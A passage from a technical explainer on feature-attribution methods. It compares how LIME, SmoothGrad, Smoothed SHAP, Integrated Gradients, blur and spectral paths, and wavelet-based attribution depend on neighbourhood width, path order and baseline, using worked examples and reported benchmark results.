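| 0.1 | below 10⁻³⁹ | 0% |

This model is linear, with a gradient of b everywhere, but LIME still fails to recover that gradient as σ shrinks because it reduces only the samples' weights. The samples would have to move towards the input for LIME to approach the gradient.

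Gaudel and colleagues therefore draw the samples at the scale of σ and weight them equally. They call this method s-LIME and show that, if the model has a gradient, the coefficients approach it as σ goes to zero. A random forest is constant between its thresholds, so s-LIME correctly returns zeros when σ is small enough. Gaudel and colleagues call such an explanation useless and suggest using a larger width or a rule-based explanation.

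They also propose choosing the σ that maximises R², the share of the variation in the model's outputs that the linear fit accounts for. Where they knew which parts of the input the model used, R² and agreement with those parts peaked together. For a deep network classifying time series, the best values of σ for three inputs were 0.0001, 0.003 and 0.02, so a single setting for the whole dataset would have suited at most one of them.

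R² has a bias of its own, however. Any smooth model with a nonzero gradient looks linear from close enough, so a tiny neighbourhood always scores well. The two-feature model x₁ + 0.2 sin(20x₂) shows what follows. These are the R² values and scores for a linear fit to Gaussian samples around x₂ = 0, with σ as the standard deviation of the samples:

| σ | Score of x₁ | Score of x₂ | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
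| 0.01 | 1 | 3.92 | 0.9997 |
| 0.05 | 1 | 2.43 | 0.87 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 1 | below 0.001 | 0.93 |

The linear fit is good for the narrowest and widest neighbourhoods, which have different top features, and poor around the width where the feature ranking flips. R² is therefore useful for detecting a neighbourhood that no single line describes, but a high value doesn't show that the neighbourhood is the right size for the question.

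### When LIME and SmoothGrad agree

The scores in this table are the same as SmoothGrad's at equal noise. Agarwal, Jabbari and colleagues (2021) prove the general result in *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations*. Their continuous version of LIME draws samples a from a Gaussian centred on the input, gives them equal weight, and fits a linear function with no bins and no penalty. If SmoothGrad uses the same Gaussian, both methods converge to the same score for feature i as the number of samples grows:

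cov(aᵢ, f(a)) / σ²

This is the ordinary regression slope, the covariance of the feature with the output divided by the feature's variance. It equals the average gradient by Stein's lemma, from the previous section.

The theorem is stated for any function, but the lemma requires a continuous one. For a decision tree, whose output changes in jumps, SmoothGrad returns zero, while the linear fit still gives the slopes of the smoothed model.

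Agarwal and colleagues used small neural networks to test the agreement on simulated data, company bankruptcies and online shopping sessions. They found that the two explanations grew closer as the number of samples increased, and judged them equivalent from about 100 samples. On the bankruptcy data, the explanations converged with fewer samples when σ was smaller. The researchers also prove that both explanations change by at most M/(2σ) per unit of movement in the input, where M is the model's largest gradient. Halving σ doubles this bound, so a more local explanation may also be less stable.

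Ordinary LIME breaks several of these conditions, but its weights alone do not destroy the link. If the samples have standard deviation s around the input, weighting them with a kernel of width σ is equivalent, with unlimited samples and no penalty, to drawing them from a narrower Gaussian with variance

s²σ² / (σ² + 2s²)

With s = 1, a kernel width of 0.75 corresponds to a noise level of 0.47, a width of 5 to 0.96, and a width of 100 to 1. The spread of the samples therefore limits how coarse the explanation can become, whatever the kernel width.

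### Shapley values and Smoothed SHAP

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its players. In an explanation, the players are the features. Suppose a model gives loan applicants an average 0.3 chance of approval. Knowing only one applicant's income raises the expected output to 0.5, knowing only the debt raises it to 0.4, and knowing both raises it to 0.8. Income adds 0.2 if it comes first and 0.4 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.3. Debt adds 0.1 or 0.3, so its value is 0.2. The two values add up to the full rise of 0.5. With more features, the method averages over all orders, and it fills in unknown features with values from a reference population.

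Shapley values are less local than they look because they depend on a reference population. *Regional Explanations* (Amoukou and Brunel, 2026) considers a model that uses features 1 and 2 when feature 6 is negative, and features 3 and 4 when it is positive. For an input with a negative feature 6, features 3 and 4 generally still receive nonzero Shapley values, because the calculation replaces feature 6 with positive values from the reference population.

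Ghalebikesabi, Ter-Minassian and colleagues (2021), in *On Locality of Local Explanation Models*, add a width by averaging the Shapley values of nearby data points. If φⱼ(x′ᵢ) is the Shapley value of feature j at data point x′ᵢ, their Smoothed SHAP score at x is

Σᵢ d(x′ᵢ, x) φⱼ(x′ᵢ) / Σᵢ d(x′ᵢ, x)

where d is typically the same exponential kernel as in LIME. As σ goes to zero, only the input's own Shapley value remains, provided the input is among the data points. As σ grows without limit, every point counts equally and the score becomes the average over all references, which Ghalebikesabi and colleagues describe as a common global explanation.

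The ranking of the features in the two-feature model can change here too. Suppose both features are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and take an input with x₁ = 0.6 and x₂ = 0.393, which is on a crest of the ripple. The Shapley values are 0.1 for x₁ and 0.19 for x₂. At a width of 0.1, the value for x₁ stays at 0.1, but the value for x₂ drops to 0.07 because the neighbourhood of the crest includes troughs.

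In the global limit, where Shapley values are averaged over the whole population, positive and negative values can cancel out. If the features are independent, the signed average is exactly zero for every feature. Global rankings can avoid this by averaging absolute values instead.

Between the limits, a wider kernel reduces the variance of the scores but increases their bias, so they reflect the model's behaviour at x less well, especially if the model is strongly nonlinear. The width can also differ between features. The paper suggests a width near zero for a fixed feature such as age and a positive one for body weight, which varies during the day and may be misreported. It also advises computing the scores at several widths and plotting them against the width. This takes little extra computation once the Shapley values of the reference points have been calculated, because only the weights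 change.

One of their plots explains a prediction from census data about a 42-year-old. The model put the probability of a high income at 0.09, but this person's income was high. The ordinary Shapley value was positive for age and negative for education. At widths above 1, both signs were reversed, so for similar people age counted against a high income and education counted in favour. The plot shows that the original explanation was unusual for that neighbourhood, though it doesn't explain the model's error.

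In their Boston housing example, the score of the local pupil–teacher ratio fell and then rose as the width grew. The authors attribute the fall to the many nearby homes with high ratios, and the rise to the feature's higher score across the dataset. They divide each set of scores by its standard deviation across features, so the curves show relative influence. Near the global limit, where positive and negative scores may largely cancel, this division can make the small scores that remain look important.

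The same paper also proposes Neighbourhood SHAP, which keeps the input fixed and fills in unknown features from similar data points instead of the whole population. Its scores approach ordinary Shapley values as the neighbourhood widens and zero as it narrows. For an unusually hot day in a bike-rental dataset, temperature had a positive score at large widths and a negative one at small widths. These signs match the correlation between temperature and rentals, which is 0.47 overall but a weak −0.08 among similarly hot days.

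### Choosing the width

Work from 2025 and 2026 has not settled on a rule for choosing the width. *Green LIME* (2025) describes the choice as still under discussion and points to OptiLIME, a 2020 method that balances the quality of the linear fit against stability across repeated runs. In *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025) give LIME's default width as 0.75√n for n features. That is 2.7 for the wine data, whereas Gaudel and colleagues report 0.75. Shrestha and colleagues argue that a width this large "cannot be regarded as truly local".

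Shrestha and colleagues compared six widths on five datasets. For a random forest on wine data, LIME's typical error was 0.041 at width 0.1 and 0.545 at width 4. The lower error is at the width where Gaudel and colleagues got only zeros, but raw error can't be used to choose a width because it covers only samples from a neighbourhood of matching size. A forest's output may barely change within a tiny neighbourhood, so even a constant could fit well there.

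Amoukou and Brunel explained a random forest's credit decisions using a neighbourhood width equal to the median distance between data points, a common rule of thumb. When they halved the width, 20% of the coefficients changed sign. They call the process of selecting a width "indefinite" because nobody knows the true local importance in real applications. They propose instead grouping data points with similar feature importance and explaining each group, which replaces the choice of width with choices about clustering.

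Other researchers use a fixed width. *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data* (2026) sets LIME's width to 0.1 "to preserve locality", with 200 samples and a penalised fit. Whether the samples keep enough weight at this width depends on how far they lie from the input.

Koriche, Lagniez and Tran (2026), in *Probabilistic Linear Explanations*, still treat locality as "a user-supplied parameter". Their σ is the inverse of a width, in that larger values concentrate the samples around the input. They want an explanation to hold for other inputs that match the original on the features it uses, and they bound the error on those inputs by (1 + e^(−σ))^k times the error of the linear fit, where k is the number of features in the explanation. With five features, the factor is 32 at σ = 0 and 1.9 at σ = 2. Greater locality thus gives a stronger guarantee,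 but the number of samples that their faster algorithm needs grows roughly as e^(2σ). The theory describes this trade-off but does not determine which σ to use. Until a rule for choosing the width gains acceptance, a plot of the scores against the width can at least show whether a ranking depends on that choice.

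## Adding detail to a blurred input step by step

SmoothGrad and LIME summarise a model's behaviour around the input. Path attribution instead moves from a baseline to the input in small steps and divides the change in the output along the way. If the baseline is a blurred image and the steps sharpen it, each part of the path covers a different range of scales.

### Adding up gradients along a path

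At each small step, the output changes by roughly the sum, over all features, of the gradient times the feature's change. A path method adds up each feature's products over all the steps to get that feature's score. The scores therefore sum to f(x) − f(x′), the difference between the outputs at the input x and at the baseline x′, a property called completeness.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, chose the straight path, on which every feature covers the same fraction of its distance at the same time. Their method, Integrated Gradients, gives feature i the score

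IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

where α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. The method copes with saturation. In the earlier model f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x), with a baseline of 0, it gives the feature at x = 1 the full change of 0.993.

A computer replaces the integral with a sum over a finite number of steps, so completeness holds only approximately. For this model, 20 steps with the gradient taken at the end of each give 0.874, and 100 steps give 0.969. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the true change, though they used up to 1,000 for a translation network. They advise checking the sum against the true change every time. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) reports the average difference between the two as a separate measure.

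Completeness holds for any path from the baseline to the input, straight or curved, so it can't tell an analyst which path to use.

### Sharpening the image along the path

Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan (2020), in *Attribution in Scale and Space*, replaced the straight path with a series of ever less blurred copies of the image. Their method is Blur Integrated Gradients, and its smoothing scale is the blur width σ, measured in pixels. If L is a pixel's brightness in the copy with blur σ, the pixel's score is

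∫ (∂f/∂L) (∂L/∂σ) dσ

with σ running from a very large value down to 0.

Blurring an image and averaging a model over noise both follow the heat equation, but blurring spreads brightness between neighbouring pixels and leaves the model unsmoothed. The blur width therefore controls the spatial frequencies in the image, not how rapidly the model's output varies with its input.

The heat equation also implies that a pixel's brightness changes during sharpening only if it differs from its surroundings, so pixels inside a uniform area receive almost no credit and those near edges receive most of it. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* criticises the blur path's maps for following the outlines of objects. Xu and colleagues describe a bias towards shape in their method, which marked the outline of the head and limbs in a photograph of a baboon, while a straight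 path from a greyscale copy marked the pink face. Blurring leaves an image's average colour unchanged, so that colour's contribution to the prediction is already in the output at the start of the path, and no pixel gets credit for it.

Xu and colleagues present the method as needing no baseline, but an analyst still has to choose the strongest blur. *IG2* (2024) objects that the blurred starting image depends entirely on the image being explained and so contains no information about other classes. Xu and colleagues also applied the method to sound recordings, so *IG2* slightly overstates its limits in describing it as restricted to images. The method needs features with a meaningful order, which the columns of a table lack.

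### Why a blurred image should contain no new features

When an explanation removes detail, it should not accidentally add new features, because a fall in the output could then come from an added feature instead of the lost one. Xu and colleagues therefore use scale-space theory, which studies families of progressively smoothed images. Its causality axiom requires that, as the blur grows, no local peak in brightness gets brighter and no local dip gets darker.

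Fading a picture to black breaks this rule because the dark dips get darker. Mixing the picture with random noise is worse because it creates new peaks and dips. The Gaussian is the only kernel that follows the rule and is also symmetric, changes continuously with scale, and makes two blurs in a row equal to one larger blur.

Gaussian blurring never creates a new peak in a one-dimensional signal, but it can in two dimensions. For example, a narrow ridge might climb all the way from a low hill to the summit of a higher one, so that there is only one peak. Blurring lowers the narrow ridge faster than the hills, which can leave the lower hill as a second peak.

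The axiom also concerns brightness, so a network may still recognise something new in an image that has only lost detail. In the experiments by Xu and colleagues, "ping-pong ball" was the label that most often came just before "lemon" on the blur path. As they blurred a violin recording, the network's prediction changed to a synthesizer and then to a singing bowl.

They tested how sensible such intermediate labels were on 50 images from each of 100 classes. For each image, they used a tree of word meanings to measure the distance between the true label and the last label on the path that differed from it. The average distance was 8.59 for the blur path and 9.17 for a straight path from random noise. This gap was only just significantly greater than 0.25, with a test statistic of 1.674 against a threshold of 1.660.

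### Reading a scale profile

Completeness applies to every stretch of a path as well as to the whole. Suppose a network gives an image class scores of 0.05, 0.10, 0.60, 0.85 and 0.90 at blur widths of 8, 4, 2, 1 and 0 pixels. These invented numbers give the following profile:

| Blur width | Class score | Gain | Share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 to 4 | 0.05 to 0.10 | 0.05 | 6% |
| 4 to 2 | 0.10 to 0.60 | 0.50 | 59% |
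| 2 to 1 | 0.60 to 0.85 | 0.25 | 29% |
| 1 to 0 | 0.85 to 0.90 | 0.05 | 6% |

The score rises by 0.85 in total, 0.50 of it between widths 4 and 2. Finding these gains takes only five runs of the network, one for each image. Dividing each gain among the pixels requires gradients and produces four maps that add up to the full attribution map.

An analyst who cares more about some scales might weight the stretches unequally. *Path-Sampled Integrated Gradients* (2026) points out that this generally breaks completeness. For example, halving the weight of the stretch between scales 4 and 2 would make the scores add up to 0.60, although the output still rises by 0.85. Reporting the stretches separately is safer.

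Xu and colleagues compared the profiles of two ImageNet classes. For "steel arch bridge", most of the attribution accumulated between blur widths of 6 and 3, and for "Maltese dog" between 3 and 0. They suggest that the network recognises the bridge from its coarse shape but needs fine detail to identify the breed. The dogs filled about as much of the frame as the bridges, so object size doesn't explain the difference.

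The blur width at which a network recognises an image may depend on the list of classes, because the probability of each class depends on the alternatives. ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds but only a few kinds of bridge, so the probability of "Maltese dog" can't rise far until the image shows enough detail to rule out other small white dogs. A network that only had to separate dogs from bridges might recognise the same photograph at a much larger blur width. A width of 3 also does not correspond to one exact feature size, because low-contrast features disappear at smaller blur widths than high-contrast ones.

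A profile of the class score can also look quite different from the build-up of the map. Murphy and Shrestha (2026), in *Attribution via Distributional Paths for Information Revelation*, followed Blur Integrated Gradients on 100 images and found that most of the attribution accumulated early, while the path was still far from the input. They summed the absolute changes in pixel scores, so positive and negative changes both added to the total, whereas they cancel in a profile of the class score. A heavily blurred part of the path can therefore add large scores to the map while barely changing the output.

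### Eye scans and other tests of the blur path

In their medical example, Xu and colleagues explained a network that grades the severity of diabetic retinopathy, a disease that damages the retina, from photographs of the back of the eye. In one photograph of moderate disease, a straight path from random noise marked some of the real lesions, but also a bright spot caused by the camera. The blur path marked the lesions but not the spot. Grad-CAM computes importance on the coarse grid of a late network layer, so its map could not show such small lesions.

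The average results for 141 scans are less clear. Xu and colleagues measured how well each map separated the pixels that people had marked as lesions from the rest. The blur path had an area under the ROC curve of 0.831, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.828 for the straight path from black. Its F1 score was 0.293, lower than 0.307 for the path from black and 0.344 for the path from noise. On ImageNet photographs, Grad-CAM and XRAI, which sums scores over image segments, outperformed the blur path on all three measures they used.

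Comparing explanations with human markings tests only their plausibility. Another example from the paper comes closer to testing faithfulness. For a carton classified as eggnog, only the blur path marked the packaging label, while the other two methods marked the top of the carton. The network classified containers of similar shape and colour without the label as water jugs, which suggests that it relied on the label.

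Murphy and Shrestha tested the method on 1,000 ImageNet photographs. On ResNet50, with pixels ranked by the absolute size of their scores, the blur path's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.199, the highest of eight methods. The straight path's was 0.080. This test used a blurred baseline, which may favour a method that also starts from one. They also checked whether the signed scores of a random group of pixels predicted how the output would change when they removed the group. The blur path scored 0.003, with a margin of error of 0.004, so its signs had almost no predictive value. The straight path scored 0.020 and the best method 0.080. An analyst can therefore use a blur-path map to find influential pixels, but its positive and negative scores are not reliable evidence for and against the class.

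### Adding the strongest patterns first

*Spectral Integrated Gradients*, from May 2026, orders detail by strength instead of by blur width. The method subtracts a black baseline from the image, which gives a matrix of pixel values for each colour channel. Singular value decomposition writes this matrix as a sum of simple patterns, each the product of a column and a row of numbers. Each pattern has a strength, called its singular value. For any given number of patterns, the strongest ones give the closest approximation to the matrix in squared error. In photographs, the strong patterns tend to be broad areas of light and dark, while the weak ones hold fine texture and noise.

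Switching patterns on abruptly would make the image jump, so the method fades them in. If the singular values are λ₁ ≥ λ₂ ≥ …, the fraction of pattern i present at progress α along the path is

φᵢ(α) = (α − sᵢ) / w, limited to between 0 and 1

with the starting point

sᵢ = (1 − w)(1 − λᵢ/λ₁)

The overlap setting w is the fraction of the path over which each pattern fades in. At w = 1, all patterns grow together and the path is straight. The paper uses w = 0.4. At this setting, patterns with singular values of 10, 5 and 1 fade in from 0 to 0.4, from 0.3 to 0.7 and from 0.54 to 0.94. Halfway along the path, the image contains all of the strongest pattern, half of the middle one and none of the weakest. On a straight path, it would contain half of each.

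The formula separates the starting points of strong patterns well but places those of weak patterns close together. A pattern with 5% of the top strength starts at 0.57, and one with 1% starts at 0.594. In an image with many weak patterns, most of the fine detail therefore appears at nearly the same time.

*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* compares the method with nine others on ImageNet, on 37 breeds of pets and on 102 kinds of flowers, using three networks. The main measure is again the insertion score minus the deletion score, and higher is better:

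| Images and network | Straight path | Blur path | Spectral path |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ResNet18 | 0.159 | 0.312 | 0.342 |
| ImageNet, VGG16 | 0.240 | 0.326 | 0.374 |
| ImageNet, InceptionV3 | 0.192 | 0.347 | 0.378 |
| Pets, ResNet18 | 0.379 | 0.546 | 0.521 |
| Pets, VGG16 | 0.526 | 0.625 | 0.653 |
| Pets, InceptionV3 | 0.344 | 0.525 | 0.533 |
| Flowers, ResNet18 | 0.177 | 0.263 | 0.253 |
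| Flowers, VGG16 | 0.318 | 0.312 | 0.322 |
| Flowers, InceptionV3 | 0.255 | 0.256 | 0.282 |

The spectral path scores best of the ten methods in seven of the nine rows. It takes only about 16% longer to compute than the straight path.

Two further experiments in the paper cast doubt on whether the coarse-to-fine order explains the gain. One keeps the gradual fading but replaces the singular patterns with other coarse-to-fine components. Averaged over the nine settings, cosine waves scored 0.273, below the straight path's 0.288. A wavelet path scored 0.335, a pyramid of blurred images 0.351 and the singular patterns 0.405. The paper concludes that the gain comes from patterns fitted to the individual image, and that going from coarse to fine is not enough.

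The other experiment changes the baseline. On ResNet18 and 500 ImageNet photographs, the straight path scored 0.156 from a black image and 0.304 from a blurred copy of the photograph. The spectral path scored 0.345 from black and 0.314 from the blurred copy, so the two paths score almost the same when both start from the blurred copy. The blur path, which also starts from a blurred image, scored 0.312 on this network in the main comparison. Much of the blur path's lead over the ordinary straight path may therefore come from its starting image.

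The overlap setting also affects the score. Results were fairly stable from 0.3 to 0.5, but on ImageNet with ResNet18 the score fell from 0.342 at 0.5 to 0.230 at 0.6. The paper's explanation, that the path becomes too similar to a straight one, can't fully account for the drop, because for pets on the same network the score at 0.6 was 0.363, below the straight path's 0.379. In the formula, the strongest pattern is complete at w and the weakest ones start at about 1 − w, so they begin to overlap once w exceeds 0.5, which may also lower the score.

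The spectral path with w = 0.4 did worse than the straight path in three of four settings on text, where the method decomposes a matrix of word representations. The strongest patterns in such a matrix do not necessarily capture the broad meaning of a sentence.

The paper states that its optimality result justifies how it builds the path but does not prove that the scores are faithful. The closest approximation to an image in squared error can leave out what the network uses. The paper's evidence for faithfulness comes from its experiments, which also include retraining networks after removing the top-ranked pixels.

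### How the order of the path divides the credit

A more basic objection applies to every path that adds coarse structure first. Suppose the output is the product c × d, where c is the amount of coarse structure in the image and d is the amount of fine detail. Both c and d start at 0 and end at 1, so the output does too.

If the path adds the coarse structure first, raising c has no effect because d is still 0. Raising d afterwards lifts the output from 0 to 1, so the fine detail gets all the credit. If the path adds the fine detail first, the coarse structure gets all the credit. On a straight path, the gradient for each component equals α, which integrates to one half from 0 to 1, so each component gets half the credit.

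| Path | Credit to coarse structure | Credit to fine detail |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse first | 0 | 1 |
| Fine first | 1 | 0 |
| Straight | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Spectral, w = 0.4 | 0.03 | 0.97 |
| Spectral, w = 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.78 |

The spectral rows assume that the coarse pattern is twice as strong as the fine one. Every row satisfies completeness and uses the same model, baseline and input. If the output were a sum, as in the earlier two-feature models, every path would give the same scores. The order matters here because neither component has any effect without the other.

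Sundararajan and colleagues use such a product to defend the straight path. They show that if one feature is ahead of another on the path, the one behind can get more credit even when the model treats the two identically. They conclude that, among single paths, only the straight one always gives interchangeable features equal scores. This symmetry axiom therefore restricts the path, although *Spectral Integrated Gradients* says that the standard axioms restrict only the scoring rule.

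Xu and colleagues reply that the symmetry condition ignores where features lie in an image, and so makes sense only for inputs without geometry. Geometry is a good reason to blur an image, but it does not explain why fine detail should receive all the credit for an effect that also requires coarse structure.

The straight path also has problems. Suppose the output is the smaller of two features, and one rises from 0 to 1 while the other rises from 0 to 3. The straight path gives all the credit to the feature that ends at 1, because it is the smaller one along the whole path. Shapley values average over both orders of raising the features, so each gets half the credit. Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective".

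A straight path can also pass through regions that have little to do with the input. Murphy and Shrestha moved a small bump in a two-feature model around a circle, far from the input they were explaining. The scores changed substantially whenever the bump crossed the line from the baseline to the input. Their method, Reveal-IG, starts with wide random noise and gradually narrows it around the input, following the model's average output. This reduced the bump's effect but did not remove it. Reveal-IG's scores also add up to the change in the smoothed model's output instead of the original model's.

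Sarpong and Commey list the path among five choices that define an attribution and recommend that studies report it. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* warns that small changes to a path can alter the ranking of the features even when the method is faithful.

For the dog and the bridge, the objection limits what the profiles mean. The late rise for "Maltese dog" shows that fine detail adds a great deal once the coarse shape is present, but the shape may be just as necessary. An analyst could check by running the path in both orders. The difference in the coarse structure's credit between the two orders is

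f(both) − f(coarse only) − f(fine only) + f(neither)

which takes only four runs of the network. For the product it equals 1, and for a sum it is 0. If it is close to 0 in a real case, the order makes little difference to how the credit divides between coarse and fine. The difficult term is f(fine only), because an image with texture and edges but no broad light and dark looks unlike any ordinary photograph, and the network's output for it may be unreliable.

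## Attributing a prediction to wavelet coefficients

A coarse-to-fine path gives each scale credit that depends on the order in which it adds them. Each wavelet coefficient describes structure of a particular size at a particular place, so a method can score structure by size without adding the coarse parts first.

### An image as a list of sizes and places

A wavelet is a short ripple whose values add up to zero, so it responds to changes in brightness but not to uniform areas. A wavelet transform compares the image with copies of this ripple at different widths and positions. Each comparison gives one number, a wavelet coefficient, which measures how much structure of that size lies at that place.

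The simplest ripple is the Haar wavelet, a step up followed by a step down. For a row of four pixels a, b, c and d, the Haar transform computes

- the overall level, (a + b + c + d)/2
- the coarse detail, left half against right half, (a + b − c − d)/2
- the fine detail on the left, (a − b)/√2
- the fine detail on the right, (c − d)/√2

The row 9, 7, 3, 5 becomes 12, 4, 1.41 and −1.41. The coarse detail, 4, is positive because the left half is brighter. These four numbers are enough to rebuild the row exactly, and their squares add up to 164, as do the squares of the pixels. A transform that preserves this total is called orthonormal.

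On a full image, the transform separates details of 1 to 2 pixels, then 2 to 4, then 4 to 8, doubling the size at each level. Each level has horizontal, vertical and diagonal details. A small blurred copy of the image, called the approximation, remains at the end.

### The wavelet form of the gradient

Raising one coefficient by a small amount h adds h times its ripple to the image. The output then changes by h times a weighted sum of the pixel gradients, where the weights are the values of the ripple. The transform computes exactly this kind of sum, so for an orthonormal transform W with coefficients z = Wx,

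∂f/∂z = W ∂f/∂x

The gradient of the prediction with respect to the wavelet coefficients is the wavelet transform of its gradient with respect to the pixels. Biorthogonal wavelets use one set of functions to analyse the image and another to rebuild it. For these wavelets, the pixel gradient is transformed using the set that rebuilds the image.

Suppose the pixel gradient is (1, −1, 1, 1). A heat map of its magnitudes would be uniform. The Haar coefficients of this gradient are 1, −1, √2 and 0, and their squares are 1, 1, 2 and 0. Half of the squared gradient is therefore in the third coefficient, which measures the fine-scale contrast between the first two pixels. The output is more sensitive to this contrast than to any other Haar component, which the heat map doesn't show.

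This reading by scale adds no information about the model, because inverting the transform recovers the pixel gradient. But if an analyst discards the signs, the wavelet magnitudes still show the contrast, which is lost in the pixel magnitudes 1, 1, 1, 1.

In the downsampling example from *Smooth Deep Saliency*, every block of four pixels had the gradients 1, 1, 1 and −1. A two-dimensional Haar transform puts three quarters of the sum of their squares in the finest-scale detail coefficients. A large share at fine scales may therefore reflect how a network shrinks its input, as well as what it has learned.

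### The Wavelet Attribution Method

*One Wave To Explain Them All* (Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues, 2025) turned this idea into a general method for images, sounds and three-dimensional volumes. The Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM) computes the input's wavelet coefficients, rebuilds the input from them, runs the model, and computes the gradient of the class score with respect to the coefficients. Each coefficient's attribution score is the absolute value of its gradient. The basic version needs only one backward pass through the network.

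Two variants reduce the speckle. Like SmoothGrad, the smoothed variant adds Gaussian noise to the input and averages the gradients, but it takes them with respect to the wavelet coefficients. Because the transform is linear, averaging the transformed gradients gives the same result as transforming the averaged gradient. With an orthonormal wavelet, the smoothed variant is therefore the wavelet transform of an ordinary SmoothGrad map, and what it adds to the plain gradient comes from the noise.

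The integrated variant applies Integrated Gradients to the coefficients, usually from a baseline of zero. The path passes through the same images as a straight path in pixel space. Applying the wavelet transform to the pixel scores would still not give the coefficient scores, because this variant multiplies each averaged gradient by the change in a coefficient instead of a pixel.

A linear model with the gradient (1, −1, 1, 1) and the input 9, 7, 3, 5 shows the effect. Ordinary Integrated Gradients from black gives the pixels 9, −7, 3 and 5, which add up to the output of 10. The wavelet scores also add up to the change in the output:

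| | Overall level | Coarse detail | Fine, left | Fine, right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of the input | 12 | 4 | 1.41 | −1.41 |
| Gradient | 1 | −1 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Integrated, from black | 12 | −4 | 2 | 0 |
| Integrated, from a uniform 6 | 0 | −4 | 2 | 0 |

The fine detail on the left ranks first by gradient. The overall level ranks far ahead by the integrated score from a black baseline, because its coefficient is large. If the baseline is instead a uniform grey with the same average brightness as the image, the overall level scores zero.

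Kasmi and colleagues recommend the smoothed variant for finding important places within a scale and the integrated variant for comparing scales. According to their project page, *Feature attribution in the Wavelet domain*, integration shows that the approximation is relatively more important than the details. As the table suggests, part of this result may simply reflect the size of the coefficients. Coarse coefficients in photographs are usually much larger than fine ones, so multiplying by the coefficients gives coarse scales more importance even if the model is equally sensitive to both.

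A statement such as "70% of the importance is coarse" therefore needs a baseline. *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) shows the same dependence on the baseline without wavelets, in a network trained on a simple chaotic system. Moving the baseline from the average state to one edge of the system markedly changed the network's Integrated Gradients scores.

Kasmi and colleagues prove completeness for the integrated variant, but only for smooth wavelets, which excludes Haar. This restriction seems unnecessary, because the proof only requires the rebuilt image to be a linear function of the coefficients, and that is true for Haar even though the Haar wavelet has jumps.

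### Results on images, sound and volumes

The main image test used 1,000 ImageNet photographs and four networks, of which DeiT is a transformer. The scores are again insertion minus deletion:

| Method | ResNet | ConvNeXt | EfficientNet | DeiT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WAM, smoothed | 0.438 | 0.334 | 0.350 | 0.423 |
| WAM, integrated | 0.344 | 0.359 | 0.370 | 0.420 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.134 | 0.072 | 0.061 | 0.162 |
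| SmoothGrad | 0.023 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.004 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.001 | 0.000 | 0.003 |

The gap between smoothed WAM and SmoothGrad is very large for two methods that use the same kind of averaged gradient. The likely reason is that the test removes and inserts wavelet coefficients for WAM but pixels for the other methods. A few large coefficients can produce a blurred but recognisable picture, while the same number of scattered pixels can't. The table shows that wavelet coefficients are an efficient way to build up or destroy an image for a classifier, but it is much weaker evidence that WAM describes the model more accurately.

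WAM has no such lead on μ-Fidelity. This metric measures whether the summed scores of a random group of features correlate with the fall in the output when those features are removed. Averaged over the four networks, WAM's smoothed variant scored 0.213 and its integrated variant 0.171, against 0.222 for SmoothGrad and 0.228 for Integrated Gradients.

The pointing game tests every method in the same way, by checking whether the highest point of its map falls on the labelled object. On 1,456 photographs classified by a ResNet, it did so in 60.6% of cases for smoothed WAM and 42.9% for SmoothGrad. Combining scales may help by pooling evidence from neighbouring pixels. However, like the comparison with marked eye lesions, the pointing game tests only plausibility.

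The audio results depend on the measure. For 400 recordings of everyday sounds, smoothed WAM had an insertion score of 0.449, compared with 0.267 for Integrated Gradients. Its deletion score, where lower is better, was much worse, at 0.252 compared with 0.047. When the classifier was given only the parts that WAM had selected, it predicted the same class as before for 72% of recordings, compared with 52% for Grad-CAM. These results suggest that WAM was good at finding sounds sufficient for a prediction but poor at finding the necessary ones. On a second dataset, of city noise, insertion minus deletion was −0.076 for smoothed WAM and 0.151 for Integrated Gradients.

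For medical volumes, the ranking of the two methods changed with the network. On adrenal gland scans, integrated WAM scored 0.106 and SmoothGrad −0.051 with a transformer, but with a three-dimensional ResNet, WAM scored −0.224 and SmoothGrad 0.115.

Kasmi and colleagues also checked whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. They reset a ResNet-18 to its untrained values layer by layer and compared the new maps with the originals. The correlation fell for both variants, but less for the integrated one. They explain that even untrained networks favour low frequencies. The multiplication may also contribute, because the photograph's coefficients stay the same when the network is reset.

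Comparing networks on the same photographs avoids part of this problem because their scores use the same coefficients. Averaged over 1,000 explanations, an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than three versions trained to resist adversarial changes, which are small alterations designed to cause errors. This agrees with earlier research that filtered frequencies out of whole images. The WAM comparison used only its maps and required no separate filtering experiment.

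### The 2023 forerunner: masking coefficients

Two years earlier, Kasmi, Dubus and colleagues (2023), in *Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution*, had introduced a method that needs no gradients. The Wavelet sCale Attribution Method, or WCAM, alters the coefficients and records how the prediction responds. It works as follows:

1. It arranges the coefficients of a 224 by 224 image in a square of the same size and lays a 28 by 28 grid over it, so each cell covers 64 coefficients.
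2. It generates many masks, each of which weakens the cells by different amounts.
3. It rebuilds an image from each masked set of coefficients and runs the model on it.
4. It scores each cell by its total Sobol index, the share of the variation in the output that involves that cell, alone or together with others.

WCAM estimates the index for a cell by changing the mask in that cell only. The estimate is half the average squared change in the output, divided by the output's total variance.

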